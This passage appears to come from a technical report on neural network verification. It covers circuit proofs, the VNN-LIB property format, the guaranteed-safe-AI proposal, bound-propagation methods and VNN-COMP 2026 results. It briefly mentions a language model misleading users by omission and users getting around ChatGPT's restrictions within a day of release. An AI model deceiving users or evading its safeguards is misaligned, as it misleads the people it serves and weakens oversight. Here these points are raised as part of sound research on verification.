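| Small colour photos (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 16.5 / 19.2 filters | 0.2 s / 50 min |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 12.6 / 15.8 neurons | 0.3 s / 10 min |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 28.9 / 29.6 filters | 0.1 s / 17 min |
| Runway images (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 5.8 / 6.8 filters | 0.01 s / 3 min |

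Most of the sampled circuits failed on inputs very close to images on which they had worked. The proven circuits all hold by construction and are only slightly larger.

The result may also depend on the values given to the removed parts. Gao and colleagues used averages, and they call this an imperfect test. In tests by Hadad and colleagues, between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with averages still held when the removed parts could take any value they reach in the region. Those tests were stricter and used different networks, so the figures do not apply to the sparse transformers, but they are a reason to check the sparse transformers' circuits on more than samples.

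### How hard it is to find the smallest circuit

Small circuits are easier to understand, but "smallest" can mean several things. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with six components whose outputs are combined by exclusive OR:

```
v1 = x2             v4 = x1 xor x2
v2 = x1             v5 = x1 xor x2
v3 = x1             v6 = x2 xor x2 = 0
```

The whole network outputs x2, because the other terms cancel. The circuit {v1, v2, v3} also outputs x2, and removing any one of its components breaks it. A search that removes one component at a time would stop there, even though v2 and v3 could be removed together, since v1 alone outputs x2. The circuit {v2, v4} also works, but neither v2 nor v4 works alone. An inspector who found {v1} and one who found {v2, v4} would give different but correct accounts of the network.

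The number of checks depends on how small the circuit has to be. In 2025, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham proposed a weak standard, which requires only that the circuit contain at least one component it cannot do without. According to Hadad and colleagues, a binary search finds such a circuit in a number of checks that grows with the logarithm of the network's size, or roughly 10 checks for 1,000 components. For a network of that size, ensuring that no single component can be removed can take up to about a million checks. The obvious method for finding the smallest possible circuit is to try every subset of the components, and 1,000 components have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ subsets.

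The search is easier if adding components to a working circuit never breaks it. The example lacks this property, because adding v2 to {v1} gives the wrong output. Hadad and colleagues prove that, under a technical condition, adding components never breaks a circuit that has to tolerate every value the removed parts can take over a region that includes all the inputs it is tested on. One pass through the components is then enough to find a circuit from which no component or combination of components can be removed. They can also calculate a lower limit on the size of any valid circuit. In some runs, the circuit from the single pass matched this limit, so it was the smallest possible.

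Checking even one circuit against the network can be hard. Take the logic-puzzle network from the previous section, with outputs y1 and y2, and add a unit r = ReLU(y1 − y2) as the new output. If the puzzle has a solution, r is 1 at that solution. If it has none, r is always 0. To see why, let D be the total distance from the inputs to the nearest choice of zeros and ones. Then y2 equals D, and y1 is at most D because some clause is false for that choice. A circuit that replaces r with 0 therefore matches the network everywhere exactly when the puzzle has no solution, so a fast method for checking any circuit would also solve an NP-complete problem.

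Trained networks may be easier than this worst case, but each check still requires running a verifier. Hadad and colleagues name this as the main limit of their method for state-of-the-art models. On CIFAR-10, the method took an average of 50 minutes to produce a list of about 19 filters, and someone still has to work out what each filter detects.

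## Stating a safety requirement as a constraint on the graph

Before a verifier can check a circuit or a whole network, somebody has to write down what it should prove. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) gives the general form as

```
for all x:  if P(x) then Q(f(x))
```

where f is the network, P is the precondition and Q is the postcondition. Both have to be statements about numbers, like those in the max network's property that y is at most 1.

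Many verifiers read such statements in VNN-LIB, a text format that accompanies the ONNX file. In version 1.0 of the format, X stands for inputs and Y for outputs, both numbered from zero. The property of the max network becomes:

```
(assert (and (<= 0.0 X0) (<= X0 1.0)))
(assert (and (<= 0.0 X1) (<= X1 1.0)))
(assert (> Y0 1.0))
```

Each operator comes before the things it compares, so `(<= X0 1.0)` means that x1 is at most 1. The last line negates the property because the file, like the logical formula for this network, describes a counterexample. A small slip can change the property being checked. If the last line used `>=` instead of `>`, the property would be that y always stays below 1, and the input (1, 0) would be a counterexample.

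### A property of a collision-avoidance system

ACAS Xu, the system for unmanned aircraft that Katz and colleagues studied, has 45 networks, one for every combination of the previous advice and the time until the two aircraft reach similar altitudes. Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading relative to one's own, and the two speeds. It scores each of five pieces of advice, which are "clear of conflict" (no turn needed) and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system issues the advice with the lowest score.

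One of the ten standard properties concerns an aircraft that is close, almost straight ahead and flying towards one's own. In this situation, the network should not advise "clear of conflict". Katz and colleagues express the situation in feet, radians and feet per second:

```
1500 <= distance <= 1800
-0.06 <= direction <= 0.06
heading >= 3.10
own speed >= 980
other speed >= 960
```

A heading of π, about 3.14, would mean that the aircraft are flying in exactly opposite directions. If Y0 is the score for "clear of conflict", a counterexample is an input in this range for which

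```
Y0 <= Y1  and  Y0 <= Y2  and  Y0 <= Y3  and  Y0 <= Y4
```

The inequalities are narrower than the sentence they replace, and they require nothing at 1,801 feet. Any turn satisfies the property, so a network that always advised a strong left turn would pass, and other properties must rule it out. None of these constraints on the scores covers whether the aircraft will miss each other, since that depends on how they respond to the advice.

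### Changing the network to fit the format

Many requirements do not fit this form. Researchers who propose benchmarks for VNN-COMP, the annual competition for verifiers, often change the network so that the requirement fits. Ladner and colleagues give several examples in their report on the 2026 competition.

In the LinearizeNN benchmark, the output of a network that steers a taxiing aircraft has to stay close to a linear function of its input. The format made it hard to relate outputs to inputs, so the proposers added a connection that copies the inputs to the end of the network, and a layer that calculates the linear function. One could do the same with the max network to prove that y is never less than x1. It takes one more operation at the end of the graph:

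```
d = y - x1
```

The verifier then only has to prove that d is never negative.

The ml4acopf benchmark puts a much larger part of the requirement into the graph. Its networks predict how to run a power grid, including how much each generator should produce. The predictions must obey physical rules, such as the rule that the power entering each point of the grid equals the power leaving it. Some of these rules involve sines and cosines, which VNN-LIB did not support, so the benchmark adds a second part to each network that calculates how badly the prediction violates each rule. The property then only requires the violation to stay below a threshold. But an error in the added formulas could lead the verifier to prove the wrong thing, so an inspector has to check that part of the graph as well.

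The proposers also adjusted the threshold and the allowed variation in electricity demand according to how easily a standard attack found a counterexample. This makes the benchmark a better test of verifiers, but a grid operator would want a threshold based on what the equipment can tolerate.

Some networks in the NN4Sys benchmark are learned indexes, which predict where a database stores a record. The original design is a tree of networks, in which the first network's prediction determines which network runs next. Verifiers could not easily handle this selection step, so the benchmark's proposers trained one larger network to replace the tree. A proof about the larger network does not apply to the tree.

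### What VNN-LIB 2.0 adds

*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) presents a new version of the format that removes some of these obstacles. Version 1.0 had no official grammar, so different verifiers accepted incompatible variants of it. It also had no number types and allowed only one network, with one input tensor and one output tensor. To compare two networks, people had to merge them into a single ONNX file that nobody deployed.

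In version 2.0, a query starts by declaring its networks. This makes it possible to write "raising x1 never lowers y", a requirement about two runs of the same network:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input  X float32 [2,1])
  (declare-output Y float32 [1,1]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input  V float32 [2,1])
  (declare-output W float32 [1,1]))

(assert (<= X[0,0] V[0,0]))
(assert (== X[1,0] V[1,0]))
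(assert (> Y[0,0] W[0,0]))
```

A complete query would also give the version number and limit all the inputs to the range from 0 to 1. The line `(equal-to f)` means both declarations refer to the same model file, so a verifier can apply results about one copy to the other. The max network satisfies the requirement. The distance network does not, because raising x1 from 0.25 to 0.5 while x2 stays at 0.5 lowers the output from 0.25 to 0.

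The keyword `isomorphic-to` declares that two networks have the same graph but different weights, such as the max and distance networks, or a model before and after retraining. A query can also set conditions on intermediate tensors, such as h in the max network. If a query uses `real` instead of `float32`, the verifier may analyze the theoretical network even though the deployed one rounds its numbers.

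Roy and colleagues also define exactly what a query means, except for what each ONNX operator computes. They cannot supply that part because ONNX has no formal definition of its operators. A working group began writing one for a subset of operators in 2024 but had not announced a release date when the paper appeared.

With version 2.0, a query can compare outputs with inputs directly. It could also declare a small tree of networks and describe the switch with "and" and "or". The published grammar includes multiplication but not sine or cosine, so the power-grid networks would still need their built-in checks. All 24 benchmarks in the competition's regular track came in both versions of the format, and four others used only version 2.0.

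### Boxes in place of sentences

A richer format does not help if nobody can express the requirement in numbers. For example, the law may require a chatbot to disclose that it is a machine when someone asks. Its developer might then want to prove that a filter recognises every phrasing of that question. The safeNLP benchmark replaces the set of all such phrasings with a set of vectors.

The researchers start with a question such as "Are you a robot?" and create variants with typos, changed words or different phrasing. A language model called Sentence-BERT turns each variant into a vector, called an embedding, which has 30 numbers in the benchmark. The researchers then take the smallest box that contains all the embeddings. The property requires a small classifier, with 128 hidden units, to give the correct label everywhere in the box. The same requirement applies to a second network for medical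 questions.

Suppose, to keep the example small, that each vector had only two numbers:

| Sentence | Vector |
|---|---|
| Are you a robot? | (0.2, 0.6) |
| Are you a robbot? | (0.3, 0.5) |
| Am I talking to a machine? | (0.6, 0.8) |

The box then runs from 0.2 to 0.6 in the first number and from 0.5 to 0.8 in the second. If "Is there a human typing this?" has the vector (0.7, 0.6), it lies outside the box and the proof does not cover it. If "Do you sell robots?" has the vector (0.4, 0.6), it lies inside. A proof that the classifier treats the whole box as questions about its identity would guarantee that it misclassifies this sentence.

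Much of the box may not correspond to any sentence. A counterexample from that part of the box could be a false alarm, and the verifier cannot detect this. With 30 numbers, the box has 2³⁰ corners, about a billion, and few if any of them will be the vector of a real variant. A smaller box would contain fewer irrelevant points but also miss more paraphrases.

### Translating from metres to network inputs

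The two levels are easier to connect when the original requirement concerns physical quantities. In *Vehicle*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues use "embedding gap" to mean the lack of a practical way to connect proofs about a network's numbers with proofs about the system around it. Their language, also called Vehicle, lets an engineer write the requirement in ordinary units, and a compiler translates it for the verifier.

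Their example is a car on a straight road six metres wide. A network receives the current and previous readings of the car's distance from the centre line and adjusts the car's sideways velocity. The researchers want to prove that the car never leaves the road if the wind changes by at most 1 unit per time step and each reading is wrong by at most 0.25 metres.

They first use Agda, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to show that the car stays on the road if the network meets a certain condition. Let p be the current reading, q the previous one and c the network's output. Whenever p and q are between −3.25 and 3.25, the condition requires:

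```
-1.25 < c + 2*p - q < 1.25
```

The limit of 3.25 metres is half the width of the road plus the sensor error.

The network does not receive metres, however. Its inputs x0 and x1 are the two readings, rescaled so that −4 metres becomes 0 and 4 metres becomes 1. This means that p = 8·x0 − 4 and q = 8·x1 − 4. Substituting these into the condition, and writing y0 for the output, gives two kinds of counterexample:

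```
16*x0 - 8*x1 + y0 <= 2.75
16*x0 - 8*x1 + y0 >= 5.25
```

In both cases, x0 and x1 are between 0.09375 and 0.90625. Someone who knows about cars could check the figure of 3.25 metres but would probably not recognise 0.09375. Vehicle generates these queries automatically from the requirement, and can also turn it into a training objective for the network and a statement that Agda can use. Without Vehicle, developers would have to write the requirement three times and judge for themselves whether the versions agree.

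The translation works because the rescaling is a simple formula, which the compiler can use to replace metres with network inputs. Sentence-BERT is itself a large network, and no formula defines which sentences have the same meaning, so the chatbot filter has no exact requirement that Vehicle could translate.

### Can "does not deceive" be a property?

For a language model, the set of inputs is easy to state, since it could be all texts up to a certain length. The condition on the output is harder to state because it depends on information that the output numbers don't contain. Whether an answer is false depends on the world, and whether it is deceptive also depends on what the model represents as true and what the user will conclude from the answer.

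*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) discusses a similar requirement, that a chatbot should never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world. One could instead forbid advice that the model "believes" to be harmful, but this requires a reliable way to read its beliefs. People also disagree about what counts as harm in borderline cases. A requirement that the model never lie has the same problems.

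Because a query can refer to intermediate tensors, it might be able to express part of the requirement. If some number b inside the network measured how strongly the model believes a statement, a query could forbid the answer "no" whenever b is above 0.9. The result would be useful only if b measured belief on every input, including unusual ones, and the labels researchers give to features are not that reliable. At best, the query would cover some lies, because a model could also mislead the user without contradicting b, for example by leaving out an important fact.

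### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues do not try to fit every requirement into conditions on a network's outputs. They propose to equip AI systems with guarantees that combine three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or limits the probability that it does not

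For ACAS Xu, the world model would describe how aircraft move and respond to advice, and the specification could set a minimum distance between them. The Agda description of the wind, the sensor and the car is a very simple world model too.

The main argument for the proposal is that tests can miss serious failures, especially when someone is trying to bypass the safety measures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its restrictions within a day of its release.

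Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible world models by how much safety they would provide. A black-box simulator trained on data is near the bottom. Models that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models proven consistent with the laws of physics rank higher still. Engineers already write models by hand for aircraft controllers, but systems that deal with people or whole economies would probably need machine-learned ones. The model can list a range of actions a person might take rather than predict the exact one, and the verifier then has to show that the specification holds for every action in that range.

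A guarantee can also allow for errors in the world model. If the model's chance of being wrong at each step is at most ε, a property the verifier has proven for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001, this bound is about 90% after 100 steps but 37% after 1,000, so even a fairly accurate model gives weak guarantees over long periods.

Safety specifications range from hand-written rules for limited problems to a complete description of everything humans might want. Between these, one option is to write the rules in logic and let a neural network recognise concepts that are hard to define, but the proof then depends on whether the network recognises those concepts correctly.

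*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists safety guarantees by design as a research area, but notes that world models of this kind are still hard to build.

### Objections and replies

Critics object that a proof applies to a mathematical model and not to the physical world. For example, engineers used formal verification on the computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. This could rule out certain design errors, but the proof did not cover the descent itself or a defective transistor. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to build such models, but the assumptions may still be false.

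The objection is strongest where the relevant science is incomplete. For example, a proposed DNA synthesis machine that provably cannot produce anything harmful would need a world model that describes a new virus's effects on the human body. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* describes this demand as "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". In 2022, simulating 20 minutes in the life of a very simple cell was a notable achievement. A map of about a millionth of a human brain, published in 2024, took up 1.4 petabytes of data.

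Supporters reply that the physical laws governing everyday matter are known, and that engineers have reliable simplified models in many fields. They also want to design new systems so that proofs about them are easy, which is much less difficult than verifying existing ones. This seems more promising for the machine than for the virus, because engineers can choose how the machine works but not how a virus affects a cell. A specification could avoid the biology by allowing only sequences from an approved list. The proof would be much easier, but the machine would be useless for a lot of research, and someone would still have to decide what belongs on the list.

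Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system can be very dangerous only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, which would mean the world is predictable enough to model. However, a system might succeed by reacting to events as they happen, without predicting them far in advance. People might also be unable to check the system's own model of the world.

Supporters and critics also disagree about how much AI can help. By 2025, supporters were pointing to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 as a sign that AI would soon write proofs and translate informal requirements into formal ones. Critics accept that AI may make proofs much easier to produce, but they see the world model and the specification as the harder parts. If only a superhuman AI could produce those, they would arrive too late to make that AI safe. *Formal Verification is Overrated* supports using AI to write verified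 software, but not as a substitute for work on AI safety. It also argues that relying on such software instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive.

Finally, a proof is useful only to people who know that it applies to the system they are using. Someone using a chatbot over the internet could receive a valid proof about a network and still not know whether that network produces the answers. Similarly, anyone can check a proof of the max network's simplest property, that y is at most 1, against the ONNX file, but the file does not show what the server is running.

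## How verifiers prove a constraint, and on what size of network

A little algebra is enough to prove that the max network's output never exceeds 1, but a verifier needs a method that also works on networks with thousands of neurons. Most successful verifiers use bound propagation, which goes through the graph and calculates limits that its values cannot exceed. On the max network, the crudest version gives an upper limit of 2 for the output, a better one gives 1.5, and splitting the problem into two cases gives exactly 1, which proves the property.

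### Intervals

The cheapest method gives every number in the network a lower and an upper limit. Both inputs lie between 0 and 1, so the limits are:

```
h1 = x1 - x2     between -1 and 1
h2 = x2          between  0 and 1
r1 = ReLU(h1)    between  0 and 1
r2 = ReLU(h2)    between  0 and 1
y  = r1 + r2     between  0 and 2
```

The limit of 2 is correct but too weak to prove the property. For y to reach 2, r1 and r2 would both have to be 1, so x2 would have to be 0 and 1 at the same time. Interval propagation misses this because it treats r1 and r2 as independent.

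For a layer that computes Wx + b, let W⁺ be the matrix W with its negative entries replaced by 0, and W⁻ the matrix with its positive entries replaced by 0. If l and u are the limits of x, the limits of the result are:

```
lower = W⁺*l + W⁻*u + b
upper = W⁺*u + W⁻*l + b
```

ReLU then turns any negative limit into 0. The calculation takes little more computation than running the network a few times, but the limits tend to get looser with every layer. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, used intervals for some layers when they divided a calculation between two graphics processors. The resulting limits on the output differed from those of a more precise method by up to 5.6 in a network with four layers of 256 neurons, and by up to 792 in one with six.

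### Linear bounds

The more precise method in that comparison is CROWN, which uses linear formulas as limits. If the input z of a ReLU lies between l and u, and l is negative and u positive, then:

```
s*z  <=  ReLU(z)  <=  u*(z - l)/(u - l)       for any slope s from 0 to 1
```

The upper limit is the straight line that meets ReLU at both ends of the range. In the max network, h1 ranges from −1 to 1, so r1 is at most (h1 + 1)/2. The other ReLU never changes its input, so r2 equals x2, and the output satisfies:

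```
y = r1 + r2  <=  (x1 - x2 + 1)/2 + x2  =  (x1 + x2 + 1)/2  <=  1.5
```

This is better than 2 because x2 partly cancels out. It still isn't enough, because at the input (1, 1), where h1 = 0, the line lies 0.5 above ReLU. For the distance network, the same method happens to be exact. Its two limits sum to (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 + (x2 − x1 + 1)/2 = 1, while intervals again give 2.

In a deep network, CROWN starts at the output and works backwards. It replaces each ReLU with one of its two bounding lines, then replaces the ReLU's input with the weighted sum that produced it, and repeats this until only the network's inputs are left. For an upper limit on the output, it uses the upper line where the ReLU's coefficient is positive and the lower line where it is negative. The final formula is largest when each input is at its upper limit if its coefficient is positive and at its lower limit otherwise.

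The slope s of the lower line is a free choice. Suppose one wants to prove that y is never less than x1. With the lower line for r1, the calculation is:

```
y - x1  >=  s*(x1 - x2) + x2 - x1  =  (1 - s)*(x2 - x1)
```

With a slope of 0, the lower bound on y − x1 is −1, which is too weak to prove the property. A slope of 1 raises the bound to 0, which proves it. An extension called α-CROWN searches for good slopes using the same kind of gradient steps that train a network. A poorly chosen slope can loosen the bound, but the bound still holds.

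Other verifiers describe the possible values with zonotopes, sets in which every number is a sum of shared unknowns between −1 and 1. Here a and b stand for the two inputs:

```
x1 = 0.5 + 0.5*a
x2 = 0.5 + 0.5*b
r1 = 0.25 + 0.25*a - 0.25*b + 0.25*c
r2 = 0.5 + 0.5*b
y  = 0.75 + 0.25*a + 0.25*b + 0.25*c
```

The unknown c covers the error from replacing a ReLU with a straight line. Each undecided ReLU adds one such unknown (*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, 2026). The upper limit for y is again 1.5.

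### Splitting into cases

If the limits are too weak, a verifier can split the problem and calculate new limits for each part. For the max network, splitting on the sign of x1 − x2 gives the same two cases as the logical formula. The output is x1 in one case and x2 in the other, so it cannot exceed 1.

This is branch and bound, which in outline works as follows:

```
cases = [the whole problem]
while cases:
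    case = cases.pop()
    if upper_limit(case) <= 1:
        continue                        # this case is proven
    if search_finds_violation(case):
        return "counterexample"
    cases += split(case)                # e.g. on an undecided ReLU
return "proven"
```

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proven, and complete if, given enough time, it proves every true one. Intervals and linear bounds are sound but incomplete, because they may fail to prove a true property. Branch and bound makes them complete for ReLU networks, provided that it solves each case exactly when no undecided ReLUs remain. However, the number of cases can double with every ReLU.

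A verifier can also split the input range, which works best when the network has few inputs. Dividing the max network's input square into 10,000 smaller squares and using intervals on each gives an upper bound of 1.01. Using even smaller squares brings the bound closer to 1 but never all the way, whereas splitting once on the ReLU gives exactly 1.

After a split, the verifier should use the fact that defines the case. Take the property that y is at least x1, and the case where x1 is at most x2. The output is x2, so the verifier has to show that x2 − x1 is never negative. Over the whole square the difference can be −1, at the input (1, 0), but that input doesn't belong to this case. β-CROWN solves the problem by adding a term:

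```
x2 - x1  >=  (x2 - x1) + β*(x1 - x2)       for any β >= 0
```

This holds because x1 − x2 is never positive in this case. With β = 1, the right side is 0 everywhere, which completes the proof. Vorobyov and Ilyushin point out that this avoids solving a separate linear program for each case, so a graphics processor can handle thousands of cases at once. α,β-CROWN, the verifier that combines these methods, has won every VNN-COMP since 2021.

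A verifier can also reuse the impossible combinations it finds. In the distance network, for example, h1 and h2 cannot both be positive. NeuralSAT, another verifier, records such conflicts and skips every later case that contains one, as programs for solving logic puzzles do.

### Exact solvers and the search for counterexamples

General-purpose solvers can handle small networks exactly. Reluplex, by Katz and colleagues, is an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a type that combines logical case distinctions with arithmetic. It first solves the linear part of the problem, and splits a ReLU into cases only if it cannot otherwise repair a solution that violates that ReLU.

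Mixed-integer programming describes the two cases of a ReLU with a variable a that must be 0 or 1. For h1 in the max network, the constraints are:

```
r1 >= 0,   r1 >= h1,   r1 <= a,   r1 <= h1 + 1 - a
```

If a is 1, r1 has to equal h1, and if a is 0, r1 has to be 0. The solver can begin by allowing any a between 0 and 1. The best choice is then a = (h1 + 1)/2, which gives the upper line from CROWN. Exact solvers and bound propagation therefore start from the same approximation and differ mainly in how they refine it.

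A verifier can skip this work if it quickly finds a counterexample to the property. Verifiers usually look for one with projected gradient descent, which moves an input in the direction that most increases the violation and returns it to the allowed range if it leaves. To disprove "the max network's output is at most 0.9", a search might start at (0.5, 0.25), where only x1 affects the output. Steps of 0.3 increase x1 to 0.8 and then 1.1, which the search cuts back to 1. The output there is 1, so the property is false.

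### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP tests how well these methods work in practice. Ladner and colleagues report on 13 tools that took part in 2026. The 2025 edition ranked seven (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The organisers run every tool on rented computers of equal cost. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit, often a minute or two.

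A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer, whether a proof or a counterexample, and loses 150 for an incorrect one. It loses no points for giving up. On each benchmark, the organisers rescale the points so that the best tool gets 100, which stops benchmarks with many instances from deciding the ranking.

The regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances in total.

| Tool | Solved | Proofs | Counterexamples |
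|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 |

Vibecheck, a new verifier, came a close second. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It combines most of the methods above, so its success shows that an AI agent can help build a competitive verifier from known ideas, and perhaps some new ones.

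SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool for comparison. It uses gradients to search for counterexamples, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs, so more elaborate methods help mostly with proofs.

The winner solved 94% of the instances, but verifiers may not settle the same share of the questions an engineer might ask. Almost a third of the instances come from safeNLP, the benchmark with boxes of sentence vectors, and the winner solved all 1,080 of them. It solved 91% of the rest. Teams that build verifiers also propose many of the benchmarks, and proposers often remove instances that are too easy or adjust the difficulty. No tool proved a constraint on the networks that recognise traffic signs and round their internal values to 1 or −1. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 instances, and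 the other nine remained open.

### Why the number of parameters is misleading

The largest network in the competition was VGG16, with 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. It did much worse on vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP (sentences) | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
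| ACAS Xu (aircraft) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 (photos) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet (photos) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| Two-level lattice networks | up to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| cGAN (generated road images) | up to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| VGG16 (photos) | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

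The set of inputs a property covers affects the difficulty of verification more than the size of the network does. Some of the VGG16 properties allow only one pixel to change. If the change is small, it affects few neurons in the first layers and may leave most of the others firmly active or inactive, so the verifier has few cases to consider. Other VGG16 properties let every pixel vary, and their difficulty depends on how far the pixels can vary. The lattice networks are large because their designers combined several paths of calculation in one network, which left most of the weights at zero. Like the max network, they have only two inputs.

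Most image benchmarks concern local robustness. For an image x₀ that the network assigns to class c, the property is:

```
for all x with |x[i] - x0[i]| <= ε for every i:   the network assigns x to class c
```

For the vision transformers, ε is 1/255, the smallest change in a pixel's brightness that an ordinary image file can record. In the MetaRoom benchmark, a camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by a tiny fraction of a degree. Each of these sets contains far more images than anyone could test, but the images in a set all look the same to a person.

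Singh and colleagues contrast such local properties with global ones, which do not depend on a particular test input and give stronger guarantees. Global properties are hard to write down for images and text, because a single pixel or vector entry has no clear meaning. In the competition, properties that cover a wide range of situations mostly concern control networks with a handful of inputs. The cersyve benchmark, for instance, covers every state in a controlled system's bounded state set, but its networks have at most about 4,000 parameters and six inputs.

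How a network is written also affects the difficulty. The Relusplitter benchmark takes an existing network and produces an equivalent one that is harder to verify, by turning neurons that always stay in one case into undecided ones. One could do this to the max network by replacing r2, which always equals x2, with:

```
ReLU(x2 - 0.5) - ReLU(0.5 - x2) + 0.5
```

This also equals x2, so the network computes the same function as before. But splitting on the sign of x1 − x2 no longer finishes the proof. When x1 is larger, the best limit from linear bounds is now 1.25, so the verifier has to split again. The winner solved all 120 Relusplitter instances, while SuperSimple solved 52.

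### Training networks to be verifiable

Developers can make a network easier to verify by using certified training. The training program calculates limits on the network's outputs across a neighbourhood of each example, then adjusts the weights to improve those limits instead of the output for the example alone. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks in the competition were trained this way, so their results are weak evidence about ordinary networks of the same size.

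Certified training usually costs accuracy. Singh and colleagues explain that loose bounds push the network towards overly simple behaviour, while precise ones make the training problem too complicated to solve well. Ladner and colleagues give results for six networks trained with a recent method. The verifier was α,β-CROWN, with a limit of 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 images per network. Four of the six show the pattern:

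| Images and ε | Network | Correct | Proven robust | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 658 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 134 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard width | 41.2% | 27.8% | 236 |

Across all six networks, 2,994 of 60,000 attempts (about 5%) ran out of time. These timeouts are enough to leave unclear which of two CIFAR-10 networks is more robust at ε = 2/255. The wide network looks less robust than the standard one, but if the property held in every timed-out case, the wide network would be robust on about 74.6% of the images and the standard one on 72.6%. The competition included 60 instances from these networks, 18 of which had timed out before, and the winner solved 38 of the 60.

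A network can also pass verification for reasons that people would not accept. Singh and colleagues' method, ProFIt, extracts the most important parts of a robustness proof and shows which image features they depend on. For networks with ordinary training, the proofs relied on features that make no sense to people. Certified training removed these features but also some meaningful ones. The proofs are valid in both cases, but a network that recognises a road sign by its background may fail when the background changes.

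### When the verifier is wrong

Verifiers are large programs and contain mistakes. The competition counted 1,135 incorrect results, 955 of them from a new tool, Agate. David Shriver, who wrote Agate, attributes its poor performance partly to a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. Agate may often have been right that a property was false but reported an input that didn't prove it. NeuralSAT had 94 incorrect results, nnenum 58, SuperSimple 14 and α,β-CROWN one. Vibecheck and PyRAT had none.

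These counts mix two kinds of error. An invalid counterexample wastes an engineer's time, but a false proof could lead someone to deploy an unsafe system. False proofs are also harder to detect. When tools disagree, the organisers ask for the counterexample and run the network on it, with special rules for small rounding differences. This check can't expose a false proof if no tool finds a counterexample.

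For example, on the vision transformer benchmark, ACT, which came tenth overall, reported proving all 200 properties, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. ACT may have found better bounds, but the benchmark's proposers had removed nearly all instances with known counterexamples, and Ladner and colleagues warn that it may therefore not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks, which is a reason to be careful with this result.

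SoundnessBench tests for such errors. It contains networks and properties built to have counterexamples that gradient search is unlikely to find, so the organisers can show that a verifier is wrong if it declares one of these properties proven. In 2026 the benchmark had 60 instances. Vibecheck solved 53 without an error. α,β-CROWN, whose team proposed the benchmark, solved 59 but got the remaining one wrong, and the penalty put it behind Vibecheck. NeuralSAT solved 27 and got eight wrong.

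Developers can also test a verifier by running the network on sample inputs and checking that every intermediate value falls within the calculated limits, as ACT's developers do. If a faulty verifier calculated an upper limit of 0.5 for r1 in the max network, the input (1, 0) would expose the error because it makes r1 equal 1. This check can catch mistakes even when the verifier's final answer happens to be right, but passing it does not prove that the verifier is sound.

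### Proofs that another program can check

A more reliable solution is for the verifier to write down its proof, so that a much simpler program can check it. For the max network, the proof assumes that y exceeds 1 and derives a contradiction in each case:

```
case h1 >= 0:   y = r1 + r2,   r1 = x1 - x2,   r2 = x2,   x1 <= 1
                together:  y <= 1,  which contradicts  y > 1
case h1 <= 0:   y = r1 + r2,   r1 = 0,         r2 = x2,   x2 <= 1
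                together:  y <= 1,  which contradicts  y > 1
```

In general, each line comes with a number to multiply it by before adding. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such numbers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution. The checker is given these numbers, so it only has to multiply, add and compare, and confirm that the cases cover everything and that facts such as r2 = x2 hold. It can use exact fractions, and its code can be short enough for a person to read.

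With such a checker, users would not have to trust the verifier, which would be especially useful for a tool like Vibecheck that an AI agent largely wrote. But a search with a million cases produces a proof with up to a million parts, and some true properties probably have no short proof, because proving properties is a co-NP problem. Ladner and colleagues cite several papers on generating proofs and say that requiring proofs in the competition is a longer-term goal. In 2026, tools had to supply evidence only for counterexamples.

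### Probabilities in place of proofs

Some tools give up certainty to handle larger networks. NNV and its successor n2v can use conformal prediction, a statistical method that draws conclusions from random samples. The simplest version runs the network on n random inputs and records the largest output. A new input drawn in the same way produces a larger output with probability at most 1/(n + 1), however big or complicated the network is. With 999 samples, this bound is one in a thousand.

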